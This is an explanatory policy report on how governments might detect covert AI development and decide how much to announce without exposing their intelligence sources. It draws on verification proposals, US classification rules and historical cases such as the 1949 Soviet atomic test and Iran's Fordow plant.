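# How governments could announce that they have detected covert AI development

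## What is covert AI development, and how could a government detect it?

Covert AI development means building or acquiring advanced AI while hiding it from those who are entitled to know about it or are trying to find out. A state, a company or a smaller group may do it. They may hide a data centre, a purchase of restricted chips, a training run (the computation, often months long, that produces a model) or the finished model, which is a large file of learned numbers called model weights.

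Governments have reasons to look for covert AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two dangers that cross borders. Advanced systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and people could lose control of the systems. States may also be unwilling to limit their own programmes if they suspect that a rival is continuing in secret.

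A government that finds a hidden programme has to decide whether to say so, to whom, and in how much detail. A fuller announcement is easier to believe and act on, but it can also expose the government's sources and methods (the people, devices, records and techniques behind the finding) or teach readers a dangerous technique. No government appears to have published a policy for this choice, so much of the relevant experience comes from nuclear, missile and cyber cases. What a government can say depends first on which rule, if any, the hidden work breaks, and then on the kind of evidence that revealed it.

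### Three kinds of covert development

A state could break an international agreement that limits AI training, but no such agreement on frontier models (the most capable models of their time) appears to be in force. In a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues study verification (checking whether parties keep to an agreement) for rules that states have not yet adopted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft treaty by Scher and others that would halt the development of superintelligence. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

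Breaches of national law are already a concern, and export controls are the main example. The United States limits which AI chips Chinese buyers may purchase. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened those limits, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also mentions a US government investigation into possible chip smuggling. In such cases the offender may be a seller or a middleman, and the AI project that receives the chips may be legal in the country where it runs.

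Other hidden work breaks no rules. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without telling anyone outside. In the United States, the debate about such models centres on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary framework for federal agencies to test powerful new systems for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, among others, are to maintain a classified benchmarking process that determines which models qualify.

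*Under the Radar*, an advocacy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that the framework misses models kept in-house because testing applies only to models that developers plan to release. The institute estimates that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public models. It adds that the government has no visibility into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, because they have never released a model. It finds the same gap in the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and began to lift two weeks later. The reportedly leaked letter named those two models but did not mention successors, although some reports said one was finishing its training that month.

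It is unclear how large this gap is. The order also lets developers and agencies decide together whether models "under development" qualify, and the institute concedes that outsiders can't tell whether this includes access or testing. The institute calls the undisclosed models clandestine, but by its own account most of the delay is routine, because engineers need weeks to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to reduce its running costs. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, four months before releasing it, so that delay was not concealment. The institute's argument is stronger on the risks before release, when staff use the model to speed up AI research and a thief could steal capabilities that the government's own defenders lack.

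The institute offers three remedies. Agencies could read the existing voluntary framework as covering in-house models. The President could require companies to submit a model as soon as it matches or exceeds their best existing one. Companies could also report regularly, perhaps monthly, on benchmark scores, computing power and known vulnerabilities. Failing to disclose such a model would break national law only if disclosure were mandatory. The institute does not discuss the risk that a government file on the weaknesses of the strongest models would itself be worth stealing. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraint can compromise sensitive information and concentrate power.

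These legal differences affect what a government may say. Where an agreement exists, the accused state has accepted the standard, and the other parties have a claim to be told of a breach. An agreement can also make disclosure easier. Baker and colleagues note that it could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, and a government could then announce the refusal without revealing any intelligence. In an export-control case, the government is enforcing its own law and needs evidence that it can produce in court. An early statement may warn the suspects, and foreign governments that never accepted the rule may be indifferent. If a company has only kept a lawful model private, there is no offence to announce, and naming the company would expose commercial secrets and tell thieves where to find an unusually capable model.

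### How a government could find a hidden programme

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator claims, and establish that no undeclared uses exist in known or hidden data centres. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months.

One proposal sets out six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. All three require access to the hardware, and without substantial engineering progress, a determined state could probably get around them. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A government looking for an undeclared programme starts mostly with the human layers and whatever it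 can observe from outside.

Satellites are among a state's "national technical means", the arms control term for monitoring tools that a state uses without the watched state's help. They can show a large building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, and repeated images can date the construction. These images can establish with high certainty that a facility exists, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens inside, since a site that trains frontier models may look like one that serves ordinary cloud customers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers. Power data become far more useful once inspectors have meters inside a known data centre, because they can then estimate the computing done there and compare it with the operator's declaration. Scher points out that treaties from SALT I to New START authorised national technical means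 and forbade the parties to interfere with them. AI monitoring has no comparable protection.

Only a handful of companies fabricate cutting-edge chips, so a government can use sales, shipping and customs records to trace where large quantities went. Good records can prove that a particular buyer received particular chips, but not what the buyer did with them. Rental makes a chip's use even harder to trace, because its owner and user may be in different countries. Foreign sales records will also reveal less as China makes more of its own chips. SMIC, one of the fabricators that Scher lists, is Chinese, and Washington cannot count on seeing its orders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, were few because China was building its own supply.

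Financial and signals intelligence can provide more direct evidence of covert AI development. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could pick up chip rentals or hiring, and that signals intelligence, the interception of communications, could help establish whether a restricted project is under way. An intercepted exchange between engineers might confirm a training run and its purpose, which no photograph can do. How certain a government can be then depends on how complete the intercept is and whether the speakers knew what they were talking about. Intelligence work has long precedent and one state may be able to do it alone, which Baker and colleagues count as advantages. But they call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties find its results harder to verify.

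Human sources can explain what a programme is for and what its models can do. A whistleblower with documents may settle questions that years of imagery leave open, but a single uncorroborated source may be mistaken or have a motive to lie. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say the results depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Scher proposes anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and payments modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also have inspectors interview researchers, as they can interview staff at chemical facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Polygraphs add little certainty because scientists have not established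 that they work reliably as a screening tool.

A company that sells access to a model typically has records of accounts, payments and queries that governments lack. Many linked accounts sending systematic queries can point to distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. US companies have alleged that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers did this. The logs can show precisely what a customer requested and when, but they are less conclusive about who was behind the accounts, and on their own they cannot prove that anyone trained a model on the answers. Tests of a finished model can help. Scher lists evaluations that look for capability gains larger than its developer's declared work would explain.

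All these routes work better against large projects than small ones. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett (2025) of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard AI chip, and Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But a frontier training run is far larger than this kind of research, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. A group that wants to push the frontier therefore needs more chips, which makes it easier to find. It also needs researchers from a small pool, which Scher puts at perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. The scarcity of researchers may help governments less as AI systems take over more of the research, since software is easier to copy and harder to spot than a team of scientists.

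An agency would combine several methods of detection. Images might show the building, sales records might show which chips were bought, and a human source might reveal the purpose. The agency can give each finding its own confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, to state how much it trusts that judgement. It might have high confidence that a state has built a large data centre but only moderate confidence that the state is training a prohibited model there. The second claim is the one that matters politically, and it often rests on the source that most needs protection.

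### Levels of disclosure

A government that has made such a finding can choose among seven levels of disclosure:

1. Silence. The government keeps the finding to itself and may go on watching.
2. Private notice to the accused. It tells the state or company responsible, and no one else.
3. Confidential referral. It informs allies or an international body under an agreement to keep the matter secret.
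4. Totals. It publishes the number or categories of detected cases and describes none of them individually.
5. A public statement naming no one. It describes an activity or a danger without attribution, the naming of who is responsible.
6. A named accusation. It identifies the responsible party and asks the public to trust its judgement.
7. A named accusation with evidence. It adds images, documents, technical data or testimony.

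The list runs roughly from least to most public, not from least to most revealing. A private notice reaches a single reader, but that reader knows the programme from the inside and is best placed to work out how it was detected. A government can also use several levels at once, for instance by briefing allies in detail while publishing only a total.

### US–China talks in late 2026

The nearest thing to an official route for private notice is the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to add this "bilateral communication channel" and to continue the dialogue about AI they had settled on when Trump visited China in May. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue and had held a first session by late September, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree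 to convene the next AI dialogue*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was then unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump was also unenthusiastic about sharing, telling reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up" (AP, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026).

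Bessent gave more detail about the channel in a speech on 10 November but did not say whether it was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed. A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff it, what counted as reportable or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described a channel through which either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. This most naturally means that each side would report problems with its own systems, which is very different from telling the other side that its hidden programme has been found.

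Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement concerns the use of AI in military operations, so a state could secretly train a frontier model without breaching it.

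The dialogue's next session was due by the end of November, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that it took place or that the channel was open. Military contacts have progressed further. Working groups on crisis communications and on encounters at sea both met in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), with the year's fourth Trump–Xi meeting days away.

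The published terms of the channel and the Shenzhen understanding do not cover the detection of a covert programme, although the channel's wording does not rule it out. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said the dialogue could address uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. A hidden project run by a criminal or terrorist group would fit that agenda fairly well, but one run by either government would not. No published term obliges a government that receives a message about a covert programme to answer it.

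## What does an announcement reveal about how the secret was found?

A government accused of hiding an AI programme will have its security service study the accusation, even if it never replies in public. A company or criminal group would study it too. Because the accused knows its own programme, it can compare the announcement with what each person, supplier and machine could have revealed. That can narrow down the likely source, sometimes to one person.

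### How the accused works backwards

The accused can start by splitting the announcement into separate claims. Suppose a government announces in October that a company has been training a prohibited model since March, at a named site, on 8,000 chips of a particular type. That sentence contains at least five claims: the site, the start date, the number of chips, their type and the purpose of the work.

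For each claim, the accused asks which sources could have revealed it. Satellite images could reveal the site and perhaps the start date, a supplier's invoices could reveal the chips, and staff or intercepted messages could reveal the purpose. The accused then looks for a single source that could explain all five claims, or the smallest combination of sources that could.

Dates narrow the search for the source, because many facts are true only for a time. If the company had 8,000 chips from March to June and 12,000 after that, the October announcement of 8,000 used an old figure. The source may have lost access in June, and an employee who joined in July is an unlikely suspect. Mistakes can help even more. If the company planned for 8,000 chips but installed only 7,000, the government's source probably saw the plan but not the machines. An organisation that expects leaks can exploit this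 by giving each team a slightly different figure and waiting to see which one a foreign government repeats.

Finally, the target decides what to change. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, uses the term "adaptation costs" for the harm a discloser suffers when others change their behaviour in response. An early draft of the book describes how the response varies with the source. A target that learns its calls are being intercepted can switch to other channels, and one that learns a site is being watched can move or cover it. If it identifies a human source, it may expel, imprison or kill that person.

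Past disclosures have reportedly helped targets hide evidence and impaired later intelligence collection. After Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders went back to the killing sites and destroyed mass graves to scatter the evidence, according to an account that Carnegie and Carson quote. Carnegie and Carson also found CIA memos from 1963 on what the United States had given away by publishing its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba. In one, the CIA predicted that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", and in another, its Director concluded that the disclosures had already impaired US collection. The Serbian case is firmer evidence because it describes what the target did, whereas the memos give the judgement of an agency that had its own reasons to dislike publicity.

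An announcement can lead others besides the accused to adapt. If a government publishes satellite photographs of one concealed nuclear site, other states may move their own work underground. But disclosure does little harm when targets lack the money or skill to adapt, or already know about the method.

A covert AI developer could respond by renting computing power instead of buying chips, limiting which employees know the purpose of a training run, or opening new accounts under different names. Some of these changes would be faster than any a nuclear programme could make. The developer could also copy model weights to another site and erase the originals, which is easier than relocating an enrichment plant.

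### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a single detail should shift the accused's suspicions. The accused begins with a share of belief in each possible source. It multiplies each share by the probability that the government would have made this statement if that source were the true one. It then divides each result by the total, so that the new shares add up to 100%:

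P(source | statement) = P(source) × P(statement | source) ÷ P(statement)

In a hypothetical example, the accused initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the government found the secret through satellite imagery, a 30% chance that it used purchase records and a 20% chance that an insider told it. The government's announcement then names the type of chip.

| Possible source | Share before | Probability of naming the chip type | Product | Share after |
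|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 7% |
| Purchase records | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 | 42% |
| Insider | 20% | 0.9 | 0.180 | 51% |

The products add up to 0.355, and the insider's 0.180 is about 51% of that. One technical detail has moved the insider from the least likely source to the most likely. Imagery is almost ruled out, because a satellite can't photograph the label on a chip. The accused still has no proof, but a 51% chance may be enough for it to start questioning staff, including people who leaked nothing.

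A vague statement reveals nothing about which explanation is correct if the government would have been equally likely to make it under all three. If that likelihood were 0.6 under each, the probabilities of the three explanations would remain 50, 30 and 20%.

The probabilities in the third column depend on how cautious the government is as well as on what it knows. Suppose the accused believes that this government protects its insiders carefully and would name the chip type only one time in ten if an insider had supplied it. The same statement then lowers the probability that the source was an insider to about 10% and raises the probability that it was purchase records to 77%. An accused party that misjudges the government's caution will therefore reach the wrong conclusion, and the government can't be sure how cautious its opponent thinks it is.

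Further details compound the effect. Suppose, with the first set of numbers, that the statement also gives the month in which training began. The government would have included the month with probability 0.2 if its source were imagery, 0.1 if purchase records and 0.6 if an insider. If the two details are independent given the source, the probability that the source was an insider rises from 51% to about 84%.

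### The mosaic argument

Lawyers use the term "mosaic" for the idea that individually harmless facts can together reveal a secret. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in CIA v. Sims in 1985. The case concerned MKULTRA, a Cold War programme of research into brainwashing and behaviour control at 80 institutions. The plaintiffs had sought the names of the researchers and their institutions under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for government records.

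The CIA had already named the institutions that did not object. It withheld the other names because someone familiar with the research could often work out from a university's name which of its scientists had taken part. The Court upheld that decision. Quoting an earlier appeals court ruling, it reasoned that a piece of data "may aid in piecing together bits of other information" even if it seems unimportant alone. It gave the example of a subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone can buy the journal, but a foreign government that learned the CIA subscribed could stop the journal from being a useful source.

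The same reasoning applies to a hidden AI project. A developer might have 400 employees, of whom 100 know the chip type, 80 know the start date and 60 know the budget. None of these facts alone would identify a source. If knowledge of each were spread independently through the company, only about three people would know all three. The real number would probably be larger, since senior managers tend to know all of them, but the company might still be able to interview everyone who did.

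The mosaic argument has no obvious stopping point, because almost any fact could be the missing piece for someone. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result in Sims but objected to how much the Court allowed the CIA to withhold. He would have protected only sources who had supplied information on an express or implied promise of confidentiality, and any facts that could lead to them. The majority protected anyone who provides information that the agency needs for its work, even if the information is public. Marshall also pointed out that the CIA could instead have kept the names classified and defended that classification before a judge, but it had declassified the lists and declined to classify them again.

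Courts have since given officials considerable freedom. The Justice Department (1989) described one appeals court that relied on Sims and would not second-guess the Director's judgement about sources and methods unless there was bad faith or some other compelling sign of error. An outsider can therefore do little to test a claim that one more detail about a covert AI programme would expose a source. The Supreme Court deferred because the Director sees "the whole picture" and judges do not. That is a fair point about expertise, but deference makes the official who wants to withhold a fact the main judge of how dangerous it would be to disclose.

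### US rules on what officials may release

US law makes the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, responsible for both protecting secrets and sharing them. The Director must protect sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure, a duty restated in a current provision that Counsel Stack reproduces in *Protection of nature of Agency's functions*. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, the Director must also ensure that intelligence reaches the President, Congress, military commanders and others.

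In Sims, the Supreme Court noted that the law, which covers "unauthorised" disclosure, did not forbid deliberate releases, even ones that could lead to a source, and that a government may want to "send a message" to allies or adversaries. The Court's example was President Kennedy's decision to publish intelligence about the missiles in Cuba. The decision to accept that risk belonged to the Director, not a judge. Whether a public gain justifies the loss of a source is therefore mostly a question of policy.

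Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets out when officials may classify information and when they may release it. An official can classify a fact only if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe that damage. The permitted subjects include intelligence sources and methods, as well as scientific and technological matters related to national security. The order also applies the mosaic argument to documents by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals alone.

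Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or an agency embarrassment. If an agency had overlooked a covert AI programme for two years, it could not lawfully keep the discovery secret just to hide that failure. The ban may be hard to enforce, because a report on the programme would probably also contain details of sources, which would give the agency a legitimate reason for secrecy. Officials with authorised access may challenge a classification they believe is improper, and retaliation against them is forbidden. Members of the public can't challenge a classification unless they know that the information exists.

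Two provisions allow the US government to announce a finding that it would normally keep secret. The Director of National Intelligence may declassify information about intelligence sources, methods or activities after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. In exceptional cases, an agency head or senior official may also declassify information after deciding that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the expected damage. The second provision is discretionary and creates no right enforceable in court. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so officials may have to stay silent about a covert programme that newspapers have already described.

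Most intelligence never reaches the public. To share it widely inside government, agencies routinely write a tearline, a version of a report that keeps the substance but leaves out whatever could identify the source. The US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2012. If the original report describes what a named technician said at a meeting on 3 March about the chips in a certain hall, the tearline might state only that the company has installed a large number of advanced AI chips at the site.

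ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* lets writers leave out details that identify a source, information from foreign governments that have restricted its use, and several other kinds of information. But the facts and judgements in a tearline must remain consistent with the original report. A writer can therefore leave out that the source was a technician, but can't invent a satellite photograph. Many tearlines are still classified, though at a lower level or with fewer restrictions on who may read them, so a tearline isn't necessarily ready to be made public.

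Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline, and 24 hours or less if there is an imminent threat to the United States, its people or its critical infrastructure. A covert training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months would not obviously qualify for the shorter deadline. An agency that refuses a request must explain why, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. If the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

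Originator control, or ORCON, is meant to let the agency that supplied a piece of intelligence keep "knowledge, supervision, and control" of its distribution, according to ODNI's *ICPG 710.1*. Under Executive Order 13526, one US agency can normally pass classified information to another without asking the originator, unless the originator has marked it as requiring permission. ODNI's *ICD 710* directs originators who impose such restrictions to use tearlines or similar methods to separate the details of sources from the substance of the intelligence. If another agency proposes wording for a tearline, the originator must still approve it.

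An announcement about covert AI development could need several such approvals, since an agency might have combined satellite images with an intercept from a second agency and a tip from an allied government. The order requires US officials to protect foreign information at least as strictly as the supplying government does, and presumes that disclosing it without authorisation would damage national security. The most cautious contributor may then determine how much the final statement includes.

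US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it, so an AI company's own logs of suspicious accounts would not normally become classified just because the company shared a copy with an agency. If the company later published those logs, it could expose part of the evidence behind a carefully worded government statement.

These rules may change. In July 2026, ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the tearline directive, but with a notice that intelligence policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

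### Clues that remain after officials remove the details

The timing of an announcement can give clues about how the secret was found, even if officials cut every technical detail. If a government makes its accusation four days after an engineer fails to return from a conference abroad, the accused will suspect the engineer. An announcement soon after a customs inspection suggests that the government used shipping records. A government can wait until several events could explain its knowledge, but meanwhile the covert project continues and the information goes out of date.

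The choice of spokesman can also give clues about how the secret was found. An accusation from the Commerce Department suggests an export-control investigation, while one from the head of a signals intelligence agency suggests intercepted messages. If an allied country's foreign minister stands beside the speaker, the accused may wonder whether that country supplied the evidence. These clues aren't conclusive, because a government may choose a speaker for seniority or public trust, or to mislead. But the accused can still use them to update its suspicions, as it can with the chip type.

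Even the confidence a government expresses can hint at its source. Satellite images are rarely enough to establish what a data centre is for, so if a government says it is highly confident about the purpose of the work but gives no reasons, the accused may infer that an insider has talked or that its messages have been intercepted.

In the United States, a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 sets a threshold for cyber capabilities, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). If officials announced that a hidden model met that threshold, its developer could compare the claim with its own test results and learn roughly where the threshold lies. The developer might also suspect that the government had obtained a copy of the model, or at least found a way to test it.

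Leaving out a detail can reveal as much as including it. In the earlier example, the government would name the chip type with probability 0.05 if its source were imagery, 0.5 if purchase records and 0.9 if an insider, so it would omit the chip type with probability 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1. If the accused expects the announcement to name a chip type and it doesn't, the probability the accused assigns to imagery rises from 50% to about 74%, and the probability it assigns to an insider falls from 20% to about 3%. The omission protects the insider, but it would have helped expose the satellite if imagery had been the true source.

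If a government names the chip type only when it is willing to lose the source, later opponents can infer that an omission protects a source it wants to keep. To prevent this, it would have to omit the chip type every time. Officials may find that hard, because they will want to use their best evidence when it seems safe. Readers could also learn something from published totals by comparing one period with the next.

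Explaining why something must stay secret can also reveal how it was found. In Sims, the Supreme Court observed that such an explanation could itself be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. An official who declines to name a site "to protect a person at risk" has revealed that there is such a person. When agencies answer requests for records, Executive Order 13526 lets them avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists, if its existence is itself classified. This works best if agencies give the same answer when there is no record. If they readily deny having records in harmless cases, a refusal to comment suggests that something exists.

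A statement stripped of all its revealing details may also be of little use to the people who need to act on it. In Carnegie and Carson's example, a government gives a peacekeeping mission only its conclusion that someone has broken a ceasefire, so the mission has too little detail to check the claim or gather further evidence.

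## How have governments announced secret weapons programmes without saying how they knew?

Governments have faced this trade-off before with nuclear weapons and missiles, and enough is public about four cases to compare what officials knew with what they published. In 1949 President Truman announced a Soviet nuclear test and gave almost no details. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a hidden Iranian plant and gave details that included the number of machines it would hold. In 2008, after Israel had destroyed a Syrian reactor, US officials showed photographs taken inside it. Between 2014 and 2018, US officials gradually made their case against a Russian missile.

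### The Soviet atomic test, 1949

Wind carries radioactive debris from an open-air nuclear explosion across borders, so another country can collect evidence of a test without going near it. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for a system to detect foreign nuclear work. An interim network was operating routinely by spring 1949, according to Burr's collection of declassified documents (2009). Its weather planes carried filters to catch the debris.

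On 3 September 1949 one of these planes, flying from Japan to Alaska, brought back a filter with barely enough radioactivity to count as an alert. It was the network's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. A second filter from the same flight gave a much higher reading, and by 7 September a laboratory had found fission products, the fragments left when atoms split. Either a bomb or a reactor accident could have produced them.

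According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme), officials settled the question by sending up every available plane to collect samples and arranging independent analyses. On 9 September, as the radioactive air moved out over the Atlantic, they asked Britain to take samples too, although the Commission's general manager feared that telling the British might break US law. Ten days later, a panel of senior scientists agreed that the evidence was consistent with an atomic bomb exploding on 29 August. Three days before Truman's announcement, CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

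By then about 300 people knew, and officials disagreed about whether to tell the public. The Commission wanted a prompt announcement. Robert Bacher, a physicist on the panel, thought that a leak was inevitable and that the government should speak first. Burr (2019) adds that the White House wanted to act before the Kremlin made its own announcement. But Defense Secretary Louis Johnson sided with the few experts who doubted the evidence, and on 20 September Truman was not certain that the Soviets had the bomb.

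The other objections were about timing. Britain had devalued the pound on 18 September, strikes threatened in the United States and the UN General Assembly was meeting. Truman thought two shocks at once would be too much, according to a White House aide's notes of interviews with him in the National Security Archive's *Statement by the President* (1949). *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff* (Savage, 1949) reports that the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, and the British Foreign Minister, Ernest Bevin, also advised waiting. The columnist Drew Pearson later wrote that British officials were still trying to stop the announcement the evening before. His column is weaker evidence than the State Department memo, but the two are consistent.

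While Truman hesitated, Savage and his colleagues wrote answers to the questions that an announcement would raise and checked them with the military. They left a copy at the White House on 21 September in case the President suddenly decided to go ahead. When he did, on 23 September, they could send the answers to officials in Washington and abroad within minutes.

President Truman gave only one sentence of his statement to the discovery, saying that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks" (Truman Library, 1949). In the rest, he reminded Americans that scientists had always expected other countries to catch up, and called for international control of atomic energy. Britain and Canada made announcements at the same time (Papers Past, *Russians Have Bomb*).

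Truman withheld the date, the place, the type of bomb and the method of detection. He wrote "explosion" rather than "bomb", perhaps because he still had doubts. Acheson told reporters that he was assuming it was a weapon but declined to say where it had exploded. Even the date could have helped reveal the method of detection. The air force chief had put the explosion between 26 and 29 August, whereas a seismograph, which records shaking in the ground, would have timed it much more closely. Publishing a range of several days might therefore have pointed to a slower method, such as air sampling.

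Burr writes that the Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they did not know the United States had such a surveillance system. Their news agency, TASS, replied that large building projects in the Soviet Union required blasting "with the latest technical means", which might have attracted attention abroad. It also claimed that the country had possessed the secret of the atomic bomb since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reports that the Russian and English versions differed slightly on whether this meant the weapon or only the knowledge of how to make it.

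US officials then gave away some of what Truman had protected. To rebut the claim about 1947, they told reporters that delicate American instruments would have detected any earlier explosion. This confirmed that the instruments existed and overstated what they could prove, since the network was not operating routinely until 1949. According to a CIA digest of foreign comment, newspapers were already guessing that the United States had used spies, seismographs or devices that measured radioactivity in the air.

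Soviet intelligence did learn the method, but from spies at the British Embassy. Britain had helped to confirm the test, and careful wording in an announcement cannot protect a secret that an ally's staff are passing on. The United States still kept the details officially secret for decades. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that when the White House announced another Soviet test in 1951, it added that releasing further details would harm national security.

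The announcement caused little panic, and most newspapers reported it soberly. But members of Congress pressed for more weapons within days, and by the end of the month an Atomic Energy commissioner was urging his colleagues to consider a thermonuclear bomb. In April 1950 a government report, NSC 68, called for massive military spending. The Soviets had kept their project secret to avoid this reaction. Truman's advisers knew about the test and would probably have wanted some of these measures even without the announcement, but Congress and the public could not have pressed for them.

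### Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, 2009

Iran's case was harder to prove, because the plant was not yet operating. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines, to raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, while highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. In 2002 the world learned that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran had to let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Western intelligence agencies reasoned that if Iran wanted a bomb, it would build a second plant that nobody was inspecting, so they looked for one.

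Iran's secret enrichment site was at Fordow, near Qom, in tunnels under a mountain. Satellite images showed extensive digging, but for some time it was only one of several suspicious sites. In Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, a British official compared the wait to a stake-out, where the watchers know that something is wrong but have to wait for all the evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that US officials said they had followed the site for several years but only reached high confidence in early 2009 that it was for enrichment.

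The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) records officials explaining the delay to reporters. One reporter asked why they had not spoken earlier, since a finished plant is harder to get rid of than a hole in a mountain. An official replied that early disclosure would have been "a terrible mistake", because a tunnel at that stage could have had many uses. They wanted to wait until the construction showed its purpose. If they had spoken earlier, Iran could have told inspectors that the empty tunnel was a storeroom and then moved the centrifuges elsewhere, though the reporter's objection was reasonable.

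During the summer, the White House asked US intelligence to prepare a joint presentation for the IAEA with Britain and France. The three governments then learned that Iran knew its secret was out, and they expected it to declare the plant first. On Monday 21 September 2009 Iran did write to the IAEA, disclosing in vague terms that it was building a "pilot-scale" enrichment plant. The letter gave the agency too little information to monitor the site. Because the presentation was ready, the three governments could respond within days:

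- On Wednesday President Obama told President Medvedev of Russia about the plant. He had met President Hu of China earlier, but had not mentioned it.
- On Thursday the three intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna.
- On Friday 25 September Obama, the British Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, and the French President, Nicolas Sarkozy, announced the finding together. Their officials began to share technical details with Russia, China and Germany, which were about to join them in talks with Iran on 1 October.

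The public statement gave much more detail than Truman's. *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, reproduces the US government's script. The officials said that the plant was on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that it would hold about 3,000 centrifuges and could not start enriching uranium before 2010. They admitted that they did not know which type of centrifuge Iran would install.

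The figure of 3,000 was the most persuasive part of the case. A plant of that size would be too small to fuel a power station but could produce enough material for one or two bombs a year. The figure also pointed most clearly to the source, because no satellite could count machines that Iran had not yet installed. Intelligence officials later said that the number came from intercepted communications and that they had also obtained detailed plans of the plant, according to the International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*. The script may have exposed even more by stating that only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the site, because Iran's investigators could infer from this that somebody had learned who knew.

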